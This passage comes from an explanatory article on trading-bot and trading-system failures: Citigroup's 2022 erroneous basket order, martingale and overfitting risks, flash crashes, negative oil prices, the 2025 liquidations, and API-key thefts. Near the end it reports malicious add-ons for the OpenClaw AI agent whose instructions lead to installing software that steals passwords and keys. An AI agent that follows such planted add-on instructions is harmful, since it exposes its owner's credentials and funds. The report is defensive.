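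The trader could enter the size of the sale in dollars or in units of a share index. They typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared to sell a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader did check the total. The field they looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index, but the price feed was down that morning and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them. If the software had left the field blank, the trader would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

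At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest, and chose to override. A warning at the bottom of the list concerned the basket's total value, but it stated only that the system couldn't find the total because market data was missing. A last window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

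The regulators' rounded figures show what became of the basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders in the trader's own system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system refused orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

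Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million. The damage could have been far worse, but the trader had sent the basket to an algorithm that spread its sales over the whole day, so even the orders that the controls had not suspended were only partly complete when they were cancelled.

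Two teams were supposed to catch erroneous orders. The one that normally watched internal orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts for unusually large orders while its staff answered clients' questions about the falling market and searched the news for an explanation. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and its email about the problem went out at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. The trader had found the mistake alone at 9:07, when they looked at a risk screen, expecting to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The screen showed an $800 million bet on falling shares, and the bet was growing quickly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and was complete at 9:10:30.

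In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early.

### Warnings and blocks

The Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes two kinds of limit in Citigroup's system. A soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss, while a hard block cancels the order and nobody placing orders at the desk can override it. On 2 May, only the hard blocks stopped any unintended sales, worth $248 billion.

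The number of warnings makes it harder to blame the trader for clicking through. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were for hard blocks, which left 646 for the trader to consider, and reading those at two seconds each would have taken more than 20 minutes. Traders were also used to dismissing them. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a similar window that turned out to matter, and explained that it came up frequently. That August, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft limits. Without that monitoring, managers couldn't tell whether the warnings ever changed a trader's decision.

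One clear warning would surely work better than 711, and the FCA still saw value in well-designed warnings, which give a trader time to pause and reconsider. But the last window the trader saw was short and showed the $196 billion figure, and the trader clicked "OK" anyway, having already checked the size once and seen the expected number. Prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions can fail in the same way.

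Hard blocks fail when they measure the wrong thing or are set at the wrong level. Citigroup's main hard block applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion per order. The erroneous orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by the time of the accident. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the accident.

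That $4 billion limit was loose enough to allow a sale nearly 70 times as large as the one the trader intended, yet the mistaken basket was more than 100 times the limit. Knight could have used a similarly loose limit. Mistakes in software or in units tend to be so large that a block can catch them without disrupting normal business, which weakens the usual argument for preferring warnings.

A hard block will still stop some legitimate orders, so someone has to be able to raise the limit. This works best when that person isn't the one placing the order, because a limit that traders can change themselves offers little more protection than a warning. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They didn't know they needed it.

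When staff raise a limit because of unusual conditions, they also need to remember to lower it afterwards. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile, and it was still 15% on 2 May 2022. Four days later the firm restored the 5% threshold, which would have suspended more of the orders on 2 May.

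### What carries over to a consumer's bot

These accidents all happened at professional firms with billions to trade and software built up over many years. A consumer's bot usually runs one strategy on one account, and at a US stockbroker its orders must pass the checks required by the market access rule. It can't lose $460 million or move a national share index, and it doesn't depend on handovers between teams, which can go wrong.

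The broker's checks give customers only limited protection. A credit limit stops an order that the customer can't pay for, but a bot can waste $10,000 in orders of $500 without reaching it. Some customers may not have their own limit under the rule, because when a broker sends its customers' orders through another broker that is connected to the exchange, the second broker has to set a credit limit only for the first, according to the SEC. The rule also covers only securities, so it doesn't protect someone whose bot trades bitcoin on a crypto exchange.

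Several of the causes apply to a consumer's bot with little change. A bot can lose count of its trades, as Knight's router did. Suppose an order goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the bot assumes the order failed and sends it again, the owner buys twice, and a bot that keeps retrying may buy many times. It should check with the exchange what has already traded before it sends another order.

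An old version of a bot can also keep running after an update. If an owner moves a bot to a new server and forgets to shut down the old copy, two programs trade the same account without tracking each other's orders. Error emails can also go unread in a private inbox at least as easily as they did at Knight.

Confusing units is an even easier mistake for a consumer to make. If an owner wants to buy $100 of a stock that costs $50 a share, but the bot enters 100 as the number of shares, the order comes to $5,000. Unlike Citigroup's basket, that is a plausible amount, so a limit that allows normal trading might not catch it. The consumer needs a tighter limit than the professionals did, relative to the size of a normal order.

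Consumers can also turn off warnings altogether. Interactive Brokers, a US broker that accepts orders from customers' own software, has a setting that submits a program's orders without any of the usual precautions, according to its *ApiPrecautionsConfig*. A recent version also lets the program change such settings itself once the owner has manually switched off read-only access, Interactive Brokers explains. The option is practical because a bot that runs overnight has nobody at the screen to close a pop-up window. But without the warnings, the owner depends entirely on hard blocks, such as the broker's automatic rejection of orders priced too far from the market, which Interactive Brokers' *TWS Message* describes. That block will catch a misplaced decimal point in a price, but not an order for 100 shares from an owner who wanted $100 worth.

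## 2013 to 2025: consumer bots, untested strategies and forced selling

Checks on individual orders don't protect an owner whose bot correctly follows a bad strategy. Two of the most popular strategies for consumer bots win almost every time but occasionally lose nearly everything, so they can look excellent for months. Owners are also exposed to automatic selling by exchanges and brokers, which has more than once turned a price move of a few minutes into a permanent loss.

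### Writing, renting and copying

People who trade currencies from home have been able to run bots since the 2000s, when the trading program MetaTrader let them write their own or buy one from another user. In the 2010s a US website, Quantopian, gave anyone who could write some code free access to price data and a way to test strategies on it. Crypto brought in customers who couldn't program. Services such as 3Commas rent out ready-made bots, and the customer only has to supply an API key and choose a few settings. Binance and other exchanges later built bots into their own apps. Copy trading takes even less effort, because the customer just picks another user from a ranking and software repeats that user's trades.

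Someone who writes a bot at least has to spell out its rules, but a customer who rents or copies one mostly judges it by its past results, which can be very misleading.

### Grid and martingale bots

A grid bot places buy orders at regular steps below the current price. Each time one fills, the bot offers the same amount for sale one step higher. Suppose a coin costs $100 and the bot buys one coin at each $5 step from $95 down to $80. The bot earns $5 each time the price dips to $95 and returns to $100. If the price instead falls to $60 and stays there, the bot has paid $350 for four coins now worth $240. That $110 loss cancels the profit from 22 successful trades, but a screen that counts only completed trades would show only profits.

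The martingale comes from gambling. After each loss the player doubles the stake, so the first win recovers all the losses and adds a profit equal to the first stake. With a first stake of $10, the total lost after *n* losses in a row is:

**total loss = $10 × (2ⁿ − 1)**

| Losses in a row | Last stake | Total lost | Chance at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | $40 | $70 | 1 in 8 |
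| 5 | $160 | $310 | 1 in 32 |
| 8 | $1,280 | $2,550 | 1 in 256 |
| 10 | $5,120 | $10,230 | 1 in 1,024 |

An owner with $10,230 can therefore survive nine straight losses but not ten, and is risking all of it to win $10. Call each run of bets a sequence, which ends with either a win or a tenth loss. One failure in 1,024 sequences sounds remote. But a bot that completes ten sequences a day gets through 1,000 in a little over three months, and the chance of at least one failure in that time is:

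**1 − (1,023 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%**

The strategy doesn't make money on average either. Over 1,024 typical sequences, 1,023 wins bring in $10,230 and one failure costs $10,230, before fees.

Suppose 1,000 people each run the bot for 1,000 sequences. About 620 will have a losing sequence. The other 380 will each make $10,000 without one, and a vendor can publish their records without faking anything. Customers who have lost their money tend to leave, so they disappear from any ranking of active users. Complaints on social media don't reliably show how many customers lost money, because some crypto users exaggerate or invent losses to get attention (White, 2025, *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*). Only the service can work out how its customers did as a group, and it has little reason to publish a bad result.

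In a real market, a martingale bot buys more of a falling asset instead of repeating a bet. Bot services often describe this as dollar-cost averaging, which normally means investing the same amount at regular intervals. Suppose a bot buys $100 of a coin at $100, then $200 more at $90, $400 at $80 and $800 at $70. It has spent $1,500 at an average price of about $76, so it can sell everything at a 2% profit once the price gets back to $78. The strategy is attractive because the coin doesn't have to return to $100. But if the price drops to $50 and stays there, the bot is down about $517, while someone who made only the first $100 purchase would be down $50.

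Coin flips also understate the risk in markets, because each flip is independent, whereas a falling price can set off more selling. A bot may therefore run through all its purchases in one bad hour. Keeping only $1,500 in a sub-account would cap the loss in this example, provided the owner doesn't add money after each failure.

### Strategies tuned to the past

Careful owners first backtest a strategy, or test it on past prices. The danger is overfitting, which means adjusting the strategy until it matches chance patterns in those prices that won't repeat.

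A worthless strategy that has an even chance of making money each year has a 1 in 32 chance of five profitable years in a row. An owner who tests 100 such strategies has a 96% chance of finding at least one with a perfect five-year record. That strategy still has only an even chance of making money the next year. In practice the 100 would probably be variations on one idea and give similar results, which would lower the 96%, but a computer can easily try thousands.

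*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of variations of a strategy is enough to produce high simulated performance. Few analysts report how many variations they tried, so investors can't judge how much of a good backtest is luck.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared the backtests of 888 strategies written by Quantopian's users with the strategies' results on at least six months of later prices, which the users couldn't have used for tuning. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. The backtested ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio, so someone who picked strategies by it would have done little better than someone who picked at random. The size of a strategy's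 past swings and its worst past fall were better guides to its later results.

However, six months is a short test. Over half a year, luck alone typically moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 in either direction, and many investors consider a ratio of 1 good. Even a backtest without overfitting would therefore have predicted the later results poorly. But the study also found that the more often an author had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short. Luck doesn't explain that pattern, but overfitting would produce it.

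Quantopian's users had noticed that strategies posted with stellar backtests typically failed on later data, as the opening of *Avoiding Overfit Bias*, a discussion on the site's forum, shows. A common defence is to hold back some prices and test the finished strategy on them. This works only once, because an owner who sees the result, adjusts the bot and tests again has started tuning it to those prices too.

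Quantopian has since closed, and newer figures for consumer bots trading real money are hard to find. An owner can get some evidence by running a bot on a small sum for several months, although a martingale bot could easily pass that test.

### June 2017: ether for ten cents

Even an owner with a sound strategy can lose heavily if a safeguard triggers a sale at the wrong moment. *Traders Get Burned In Ethereum Flash Crash* (Roberts, 2017) explains that GDAX, an exchange run by Coinbase, let customers buy the cryptocurrency ether with borrowed money and place stop-loss orders. On 21 June 2017, someone placed a single market order on GDAX to sell millions of dollars' worth of ether.

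According to the head of GDAX, quoted in Finance Magnates' *Ethereum Flash Crash Causes ETH to Temporarily Trade as Low as $0.10* (2017), the sell order used up the buy orders from $317.81 down to $224.48, a fall of 29.4%. That set off about 800 stop-loss orders and forced sales of ether that customers had bought with borrowed money, and the price briefly fell to $0.10.

As in the Flash Crash, the stop-loss orders sold at whatever price they could get, because a stop-loss order sets the price that triggers a sale but doesn't guarantee the sale price. Each sale used up the best remaining buy order, which pushed the price down towards the next customer's trigger. A customer with 10 ether and a trigger at $250 might have expected about $2,500, but would have received $10 if the best remaining buyer was offering $1, and then seen the price recover.

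A stop-limit order adds a lowest acceptable price. With a trigger at $250 and a limit of $240, the same customer would have either sold for at least $240 or kept the ether. That would have worked well on GDAX, but in a lasting decline the order may never fill, leaving the owner with the asset as its price keeps falling. An order can't guarantee both a sale and a price unless the broker promises to make up the difference.

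Coinbase initially told these customers "tough luck", in the words of Fortune (2017), but two days after the crash it promised to restore the accounts of those who had suffered a stop-loss sale or a margin call to their value just before the price collapsed. Bitcoinist reports that the company used its own money. GDAX maintained that all the trades had gone through properly, and people who had bought ether for almost nothing kept it, according to BetaNews' *GDAX exchange reimburses customers affected by Ethereum price crash* (2017). The promise covered only automatic sales, so customers who had panicked and sold by hand had no claim.

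Finance Magnates' *US Regulators Investigate Coinbase Over Ethereum Flash Crash* reports that the CFTC looked into the crash, though Coinbase told reporters it was unaware of a formal investigation. The exchange lacked a safeguard. GDAX temporarily stopped ether trading in response to the crash, but it had accepted a market order that could drive the price down by almost a third. Coinbase now limits how far a market order can move from the current price, which addresses this gap.

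### April 2020: oil below zero

Interactive Brokers had nearly the opposite problem in April 2020, when its software rejected a real price. The pandemic had cut demand for oil so sharply that storage was running out, and people holding contracts for May delivery were willing to pay others to take them. On 20 April the main US oil contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel. Some of the broker's customers had bought related contracts that settled in cash at the same price, so they owed money even though their contracts didn't involve delivery of any oil.

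The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) is a settlement order whose findings the broker neither admitted nor denied. CME Group had published notices about possible negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and the last offered firms a chance to test their systems. Interactive Brokers had begun testing the necessary changes but hadn't put them into use.

Its price feed therefore rejected the negative prices as errors. Customers couldn't see the real price, place limit orders below zero, or enter orders to close their positions once the price had gone negative. The system that values accounts didn't receive the prices either, so it overstated the value of these customers' accounts. That system normally sells positions when an account's collateral runs short, but it placed no orders to sell theirs.

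A second fault had let some customers buy too many contracts. The broker normally required $8,462.50 in the account for each contract on one of the affected markets, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's current value. The cap is reasonable if a price can't fall below zero, because the buyer can't lose more than the contract is worth. As oil approached zero, the cap reduced the money required for each contract, and customers could open more than three times as many as the normal rule allowed.

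Suppose a customer had $10,000 when oil cost $2.50 a barrel. A contract covers 1,000 barrels, so it was worth $2,500, and the customer could buy four. The normal requirement would have allowed only one. By settlement each contract had lost $40,130, so a customer with four would have lost $160,520 and owed the broker about $150,000. With one contract, the customer would still have owed about $30,000.

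Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million, an average of about $304,000 each, partly by forgiving debts. The offer covered only losses below zero, so customers still bore the fall from their purchase price to zero. To qualify, they had to have held their contracts until settlement and been logged in during the 22 minutes when the contracts traded below zero. The login condition was a reasonable test of who might have acted on a correct price, but it excluded people who had left their positions unattended, which is the usual reason for using a bot. It is unclear from the order whether a bot's own connection counted as being logged in. The CFTC also imposed a $1.75 million penalty.

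Interactive Brokers corrected the margin calculation within two days and later stopped customers from opening such contracts in their last five trading days. Rejecting impossible prices is a sensible safeguard that would have helped the Citigroup trader whose screen used −1 to mark a missing price. But the systems at Interactive Brokers failed by continuing to value accounts without the rejected prices, when they could have blocked new purchases and alerted somebody. A bot that rejects a strange price should take both of those steps.

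### October 2025: $19 billion of forced selling

The largest wave of forced selling in crypto's history began on 10 October 2025. Most of it involved perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) reports that some exchanges let customers, including ordinary consumers, take positions worth up to 150 times their stake. A price move of 0.7% against the customer then wipes out the stake. When the stake is nearly gone, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called liquidation. Exchanges usually don't guarantee a warning first.

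*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example with less leverage. A trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position that gains if a coin rises. The exchange plans to liquidate after a 9% fall, while $100 of the stake is left. If the price drops suddenly and the exchange can sell only at 12% below the starting point, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the $200 that the trader's stake doesn't.

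At 4:50 p.m. in New York, after the US stock market had closed, President Trump announced on social media that he would impose a 100% tariff on China. Bitcoin fell more than 10% within minutes, and the median cryptocurrency fell about 54%, according to figures from the trading firm Wintermute that White reports. Each liquidation added another sale, which lowered prices and caused more liquidations. No shared system could pause trading across exchanges.

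Exchanges liquidated nearly 1.7 million traders within 24 hours, according to data cited in CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues describe the usual figure for the crash, $19 billion, as losses, but other reports use it for the total size of the positions closed. The second reading fits how liquidation works, since closing a $10,000 position at ten times leverage costs its owner about $1,000. However, $19 billion is a lower bound, because many exchanges report only one or two liquidations a second, however many take place.

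Customers of Binance and Kraken reported that some stop-loss orders never triggered, a more basic failure than the one on GDAX. Several exchanges also had outages that kept people from trading. Even when a stop-loss order triggers, there may be no buyer in such a market, the law firm Seward & Kissel warns. On Binance, the Cosmos token momentarily appeared to fall from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. Binance blamed some of these extreme prices on limit orders that had been standing for years, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

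Some customers lost positions because Binance undervalued their collateral. They had put up USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, or tokens that represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and Solana. During the crash, these tokens traded on Binance far below their intended values, and USDe fell to about $0.65. A customer with 1,000 USDe would then have had about $650 of collateral instead of $1,000, and Binance could liquidate their position even if the price of the asset they were trading hadn't moved. Seward & Kissel note that the valuation relied on a single source and suggest that an index of prices from several exchanges might have changed the outcome.

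Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had held the three tokens during a 40-minute window. Liquidations linked to those tokens reportedly caused $600 million in losses. Two days later Binance announced another $300 million for users whose positions it had liquidated and $100 million in low-interest loans for institutions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

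Binance admits technical problems but denies causing the crash. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The timing mostly supports him, at least for the three tokens. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) dates the main wave of liquidations on Hyperliquid, a rival exchange with public trading records, to between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Binance's compensation window did not open until 21:36. The faulty valuations probably worsened the losses of Binance's customers without starting the fall.

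### When an exchange closes a winning position

Every perpetual future has someone on the other side, so an exchange that can't collect from the losers can't pay the winners in full. Exchanges keep insurance funds for this, and Binance's shrank by about $188 million that day. When the fund isn't enough, many exchanges use automatic deleveraging. The exchange matches a loser whose stake is gone with a winning customer and closes both positions at the price where the loser's stake ran out. The winner keeps their stake but gives up part of the profit. Most exchanges rank winners by profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-ranked positions first.

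Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. In later work, Chitra and colleagues found that a better algorithm could have cut the excess to about $3 million. The $650 million in the Protos headline *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* matches the value of the positions that Chitra links to the excess, not the profit their owners lost.

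Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, replied that deleveraging had made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall, because it closed bets on falling prices at a good moment. Both claims could be true. Prices partly recovered afterwards, so a trader who was only betting on a fall may have been lucky to be forced out near the bottom.

A trader who was using the bet as protection may have done much worse. Suppose a bot holds $10,000 of a coin and an equal bet against it, a common way to earn the regular payments that perpetual futures often provide while avoiding price risk. The coin falls 20%, and the exchange closes the bet with a $2,000 profit. The coin then falls to half its original price. The bot now has $5,000 of the coin and $2,000 in cash, a loss of $3,000. If the exchange had left the bet open, the bot would have lost almost nothing.

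Professional market makers hold many such pairs, which may be why the exchange BitMEX concluded that the crash had hurt them more than ordinary traders (Jaupi, *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*). White similarly reports that consumers suffered most of the liquidations but institutions lost more money. The professionals could at least watch both halves of a hedge. A consumer's bot has to check with the exchange which positions it still holds, and it needs a rule for selling the coin when the other half of the hedge is gone. Otherwise, it can keep reporting a balanced position while its owner is fully exposed to the fall.

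## 2018 to 2026: stolen API keys and compromised bot services

A thief who steals a bot's API key can empty the owner's account even if the bot follows a sensible strategy correctly, because an exchange accepts any order that arrives with a valid key. Services that run bots for many customers add to the risk by storing all the keys in one place. In 2022, 3Commas held almost a million keys, and about 100,000 of them leaked.

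### How a key that can't withdraw still loses the money

Even a key that can only trade lets a thief make the victim's account overpay for a coin the thief is selling. Suppose a rarely traded coin is worth $1, and a thief who owns 1,000 of them gets a victim's account to buy them all for $10 each:

**loss = coins bought × (price paid − market price) = 1,000 × ($10 − $1) = $9,000**

The victim has swapped $10,000 for coins worth $1,000, in a trade that the key's permissions allowed. The thief now has the $10,000 in their own account, as the proceeds of what looks like an ordinary sale, and can withdraw it with their own credentials.

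The coin has to be obscure. If the victim's account bought bitcoin, thousands of other sellers would compete to fill the order near the market price, and the thief would get almost nothing. Exchanges can watch for a sudden rush to buy a coin that hardly anyone trades, because such a rush is unusual.

### Binance in 2018 and 2019

On 7 March 2018 Binance's automatic monitoring caught a rush of this kind in a small coin called Viacoin. Binance (2018) explained the next day that thieves had spent about two months phishing, or tricking customers into entering their login details on a fake website. Many customers fell for addresses that differed from Binance's only by a dot under two letters. The thieves created a trading key in each account and waited.

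Within two minutes on 7 March, the thieves used the keys to buy large amounts of Viacoin while 31 accounts of their own were selling it. They immediately tried to withdraw the proceeds, but Binance's monitoring system had already halted all withdrawals. Binance also froze the Viacoin that the thieves had deposited to sell, so they lost money.

Binance announced that all funds were safe. The exchange's own funds were, but some customers lost money. Some victims' accounts had bought coins from ordinary traders who happened to be selling, and Binance said it could not reverse those trades. Reversing them would have passed the loss to those traders. The exchange then offered a reward worth $250,000 for information leading to the thieves' arrest, according to Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018).

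Fourteen months later, on 7 May 2019, thieves succeeded in withdrawing 7,000 bitcoin from Binance in a single transaction, worth about $40.6 million according to Bitdefender. Binance (2019) reported that they had obtained a large number of API keys and two-factor codes, the one-time codes that confirm a login or a withdrawal. It didn't explain how they had combined these to withdraw the money. The transaction passed the exchange's security checks and set off alarms only after it had gone through, when nobody could reverse it.

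Binance covered the whole loss from an emergency fund and suspended deposits and withdrawals for what it expected to be a week. It kept trading open, although it warned that the thieves might still control some accounts. It argued that they had little incentive to move prices while withdrawals were disabled. That is mostly right, but a thief with a bet on another exchange could still have profited.

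### 3Commas, October to December 2022

Binance discovered the theft and could also freeze the accounts itself. When keys leaked from 3Commas, an Estonian company that had offered trading bots since 2017, the money disappeared from accounts at other companies. 3Commas' *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges*, published that December, gives the company's version of the first weeks.

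Two 3Commas customers reported suspicious activity on 20 October. The next day technicians found that somebody had drained customers' exchange accounts with loss-making trades. The thieves had opened 3Commas accounts and connected other people's exchange keys to them. Most of these early thefts took place on the exchange FTX, which disabled the stolen keys it knew about. 3Commas stopped customers from connecting a key already in use in another customer's account.

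On 31 October, Binance contacted 3Commas about abnormal trading in some Binance customers' accounts. This time the orders had not passed through 3Commas, so somebody was using the API keys directly.

3Commas maintained that customers had lost their keys to phishing or malware. It pointed to fake 3Commas websites and to stolen keys that had never been connected to its service, which is decent evidence that phishing caused some of the thefts. It also argued that a breach would have exposed every key, whereas the thefts had affected fewer than 0.02% of them, or at most about 200. This argument was much weaker, because a thief who has copied 100,000 keys can start with the richest accounts.

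In December 2022, screenshots circulated that supposedly showed leaked keys. 3Commas said the screenshots were fake and called the accusations "false rumors" (ForkLog, *API-Key Leaks and Exchange Inaction*, 2023). On 28 December, an anonymous person claimed to have about 100,000 keys from the company's database and published roughly 10,000. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, told anyone who had ever given 3Commas a key to disable it immediately. The head of 3Commas, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed the same day that the data was real and asked exchanges to revoke every key connected to the service (SiliconANGLE, *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack*, 2022).

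On 29 December, almost ten weeks after the first complaints, 3Commas admitted in its *Notice on API data disclosure incident* that it had learned of the leak from the same public post as its customers. By then it had searched its logs, reviewed its code, checked employees' access, and hired an outside consultant. It had found no evidence of a leak and had taken that as a reason to believe that its database was safe.

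Nobody has established how the keys got out. The anonymous poster implied that somebody at 3Commas had sold them. ForkLog reported that former developers anonymously told the security project HAPI that an insider could have leaked them. 3Commas said it had found no evidence of this, and *Explained* (Behnke, 2023) also treats the claim as unproven.

A related dispute is whether 3Commas encrypted the keys. *3Commas Fails to Protect Users’ Crypto Accounts from Theft, Class Action Alleges* reports that customers who sued the company allege it did not. 3Commas says that it did and that it stored the means of decryption separately. Even if 3Commas is right, a bot service has to decrypt a customer's secret to place an order, so encryption protects the secrets if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if someone gains access to the system that decrypts them.

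### Who could cancel the keys

3Commas could ask the exchanges to cancel the keys but couldn't cancel them itself, because the exchanges had issued them. Jason Kent of the security company Cequence told SiliconANGLE that this made the clean-up harder, because the exchanges hadn't suffered the breach and were less eager to act. In The CyberWire's *Cryptocurrency trading service 3Commas admits victimization in breach*, Kent also doubted that telling customers to cancel their own keys would work, since somebody would have to reach all of them and check that they had done it.

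HAPI also blamed the exchanges. It found that Binance knew about the thefts by November and that Binance, KuCoin and Coinbase were slow to tell customers about deactivating their keys. All the exchanges had disabled the 3Commas keys by 19 January 2023.

The delay was expensive. HAPI dates only four thefts, worth $470,000, to October, but puts the losses of November's victims at $14.9 million. Its total by 10 January was $27.3 million, so about $12 million of the losses must have come later. If the exchanges had revoked every 3Commas key at the end of October, they would have prevented nearly all of these losses. They would also have disconnected hundreds of thousands of working bots, some with open positions, over a few complaints, while 3Commas was insisting that nothing was wrong. Revoking the keys still looks like the better choice, because an owner can replace a cancelled key in minutes,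 but that was harder to see in October than in January.

### What the customers lost and got back

The loss estimates differ mainly because they count different people. Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak* reports the lowest figure, which comes from the independent investigator ZachXBT.

| Loss | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| $14.8 million | 44 cases in which ZachXBT had verified the victim's identity and account by late December 2022 |
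| About $20 million | Behnke's estimate of everything stolen with the keys, with no number of victims |
| Nearly $22 million | Losses alleged in a lawsuit of January 2023, which mentions at least 48 victims in October and November |
| $27.3 million | 86 victims in 32 countries whose losses HAPI had verified by 10 January 2023 |

Even the highest figure, HAPI's, leaves out the thefts at FTX, because it covers only victims with accounts at Binance, KuCoin, Coinbase Pro and Bittrex. Six people lost more than $1 million each and together account for about two thirds of the total. The other 80 lost about $112,000 on average.

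White confirms in *Issue 15* that some FTX customers received compensation. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised the victims $6 million but called it a "one time thing", according to Blockworks' *FTX To Reimburse $6M to 3Commas Phishing Attack Victims*. FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after that promise.

Customers of other exchanges fared worse. Binance and 3Commas both refused to reimburse a trader known as CoinMamba, saying nobody could verify whether the trader's API key had been stolen. That put the burden of proof on the trader, who had the least access to the evidence. Only Binance could see who had traded with the account, and only 3Commas could examine its own systems.

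Thirteen customers sued 3Commas in California in January 2023, and three others filed a second case the following year, The Mehdi Firm's *Tritt v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* (2024). The parties in the first case argued for three years over whether a Californian court could hear a claim against an Estonian company. A trial court decided in September 2024 that it could not, but in March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one in *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026). The majority noted, among other things, that the company's privacy policy had a section on Californians' rights and that the company charged tax based on where customers lived. The dissenting judge replied that the customers had not shown 3Commas knew they were in California.

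The ruling sent the case back for further proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Revive Data Breach Suit Over Millions in Crypto Losses* (2026). More than three years after the thefts, no court had considered whether 3Commas owed its customers anything.

### Bots that hold private keys

Some bots trade directly on a blockchain instead of through an exchange. Customers control them by sending messages on Telegram. The service typically creates a wallet for each customer and keeps the private key, so the customer trusts the service with everything in the wallet.

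In October 2023 thieves robbed customers of two of these services, Maestro and Unibot, within about a week. They took roughly half a million dollars from each group without needing any private keys. Before a bot can sell a token, the customer's wallet must give the service's trading program on the blockchain permission to move it, and that permission usually stays in force after the sale. Both services' programs had a flaw that let outsiders use these permissions to take customers' tokens. Customers could protect their remaining tokens only by cancelling the permission or moving the tokens to another wallet.

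Thieves took about $3 million from 11 customers of another service, Banana Gun, in September 2024. The company said a flaw in the system that handled its Telegram messages had let the thieves order transfers out of customers' wallets.

All three services promised to repay the victims from their own money. Most 3Commas customers got no such offer, although 3Commas had narrower powers over their funds. One likely reason for the difference is that blockchain records are public. Anyone could see which wallets had lost tokens and through which program, so it was hard to argue that the customers had been careless. But repayment still depended on each service having enough money and wanting to stay in business.

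### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

Owners of AI agents face a newer version of the fake website, the malicious add-on. Many agents accept add-ons, which are packages of instructions and code for new tasks, and anyone can publish one. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 in ClawHub, a public catalogue for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Many posed as crypto tools, including wallet trackers and trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Their instructions began with installing another program, which stole passwords and keys from the user's computer.

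Restricting one API key may help little here, because the malicious program can collect every other credential on the same machine, including private keys and saved passwords. It may also be able to send orders from the owner's own internet address. Running the agent on a separate computer or server that holds only one restricted key would limit the theft to what that key can access.

### How the usual defences would have done

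HAPI describes an account that held 50 bitcoin before the thieves started trading with it and the equivalent of 7 afterwards. The most common advice to bot owners is to leave out withdrawal permission, which saved only 14% of the money in this case. But the restriction also forces the thief to trade on the exchange and collect the money in an account there, which the exchange can freeze and usually has identity documents for. Binance could stop the thieves in 2018 only because they had to take this extra step.

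Narrower permissions would have helped more. If a bot trades only bitcoin and ether, and its key allows orders in nothing else, a thief would find the key almost useless for making the owner's account buy an obscure coin at an inflated price.

An IP allowlist, which restricts a key to specified internet addresses, would have stopped some of the 3Commas thefts. In November the thieves sent orders from outside the company, so an exchange that accepted orders only from 3Commas' servers would have refused them. An allowlist would not have stopped the October thieves, who had connected the stolen keys to their own 3Commas accounts, so their orders came from the same servers as everyone else's. By HAPI's figures, far more was lost after October than during it, so an allowlist would probably have prevented most of the 3Commas losses. It might not have helped in 2018, because the thieves had created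 the keys themselves and could have chosen the permitted addresses.

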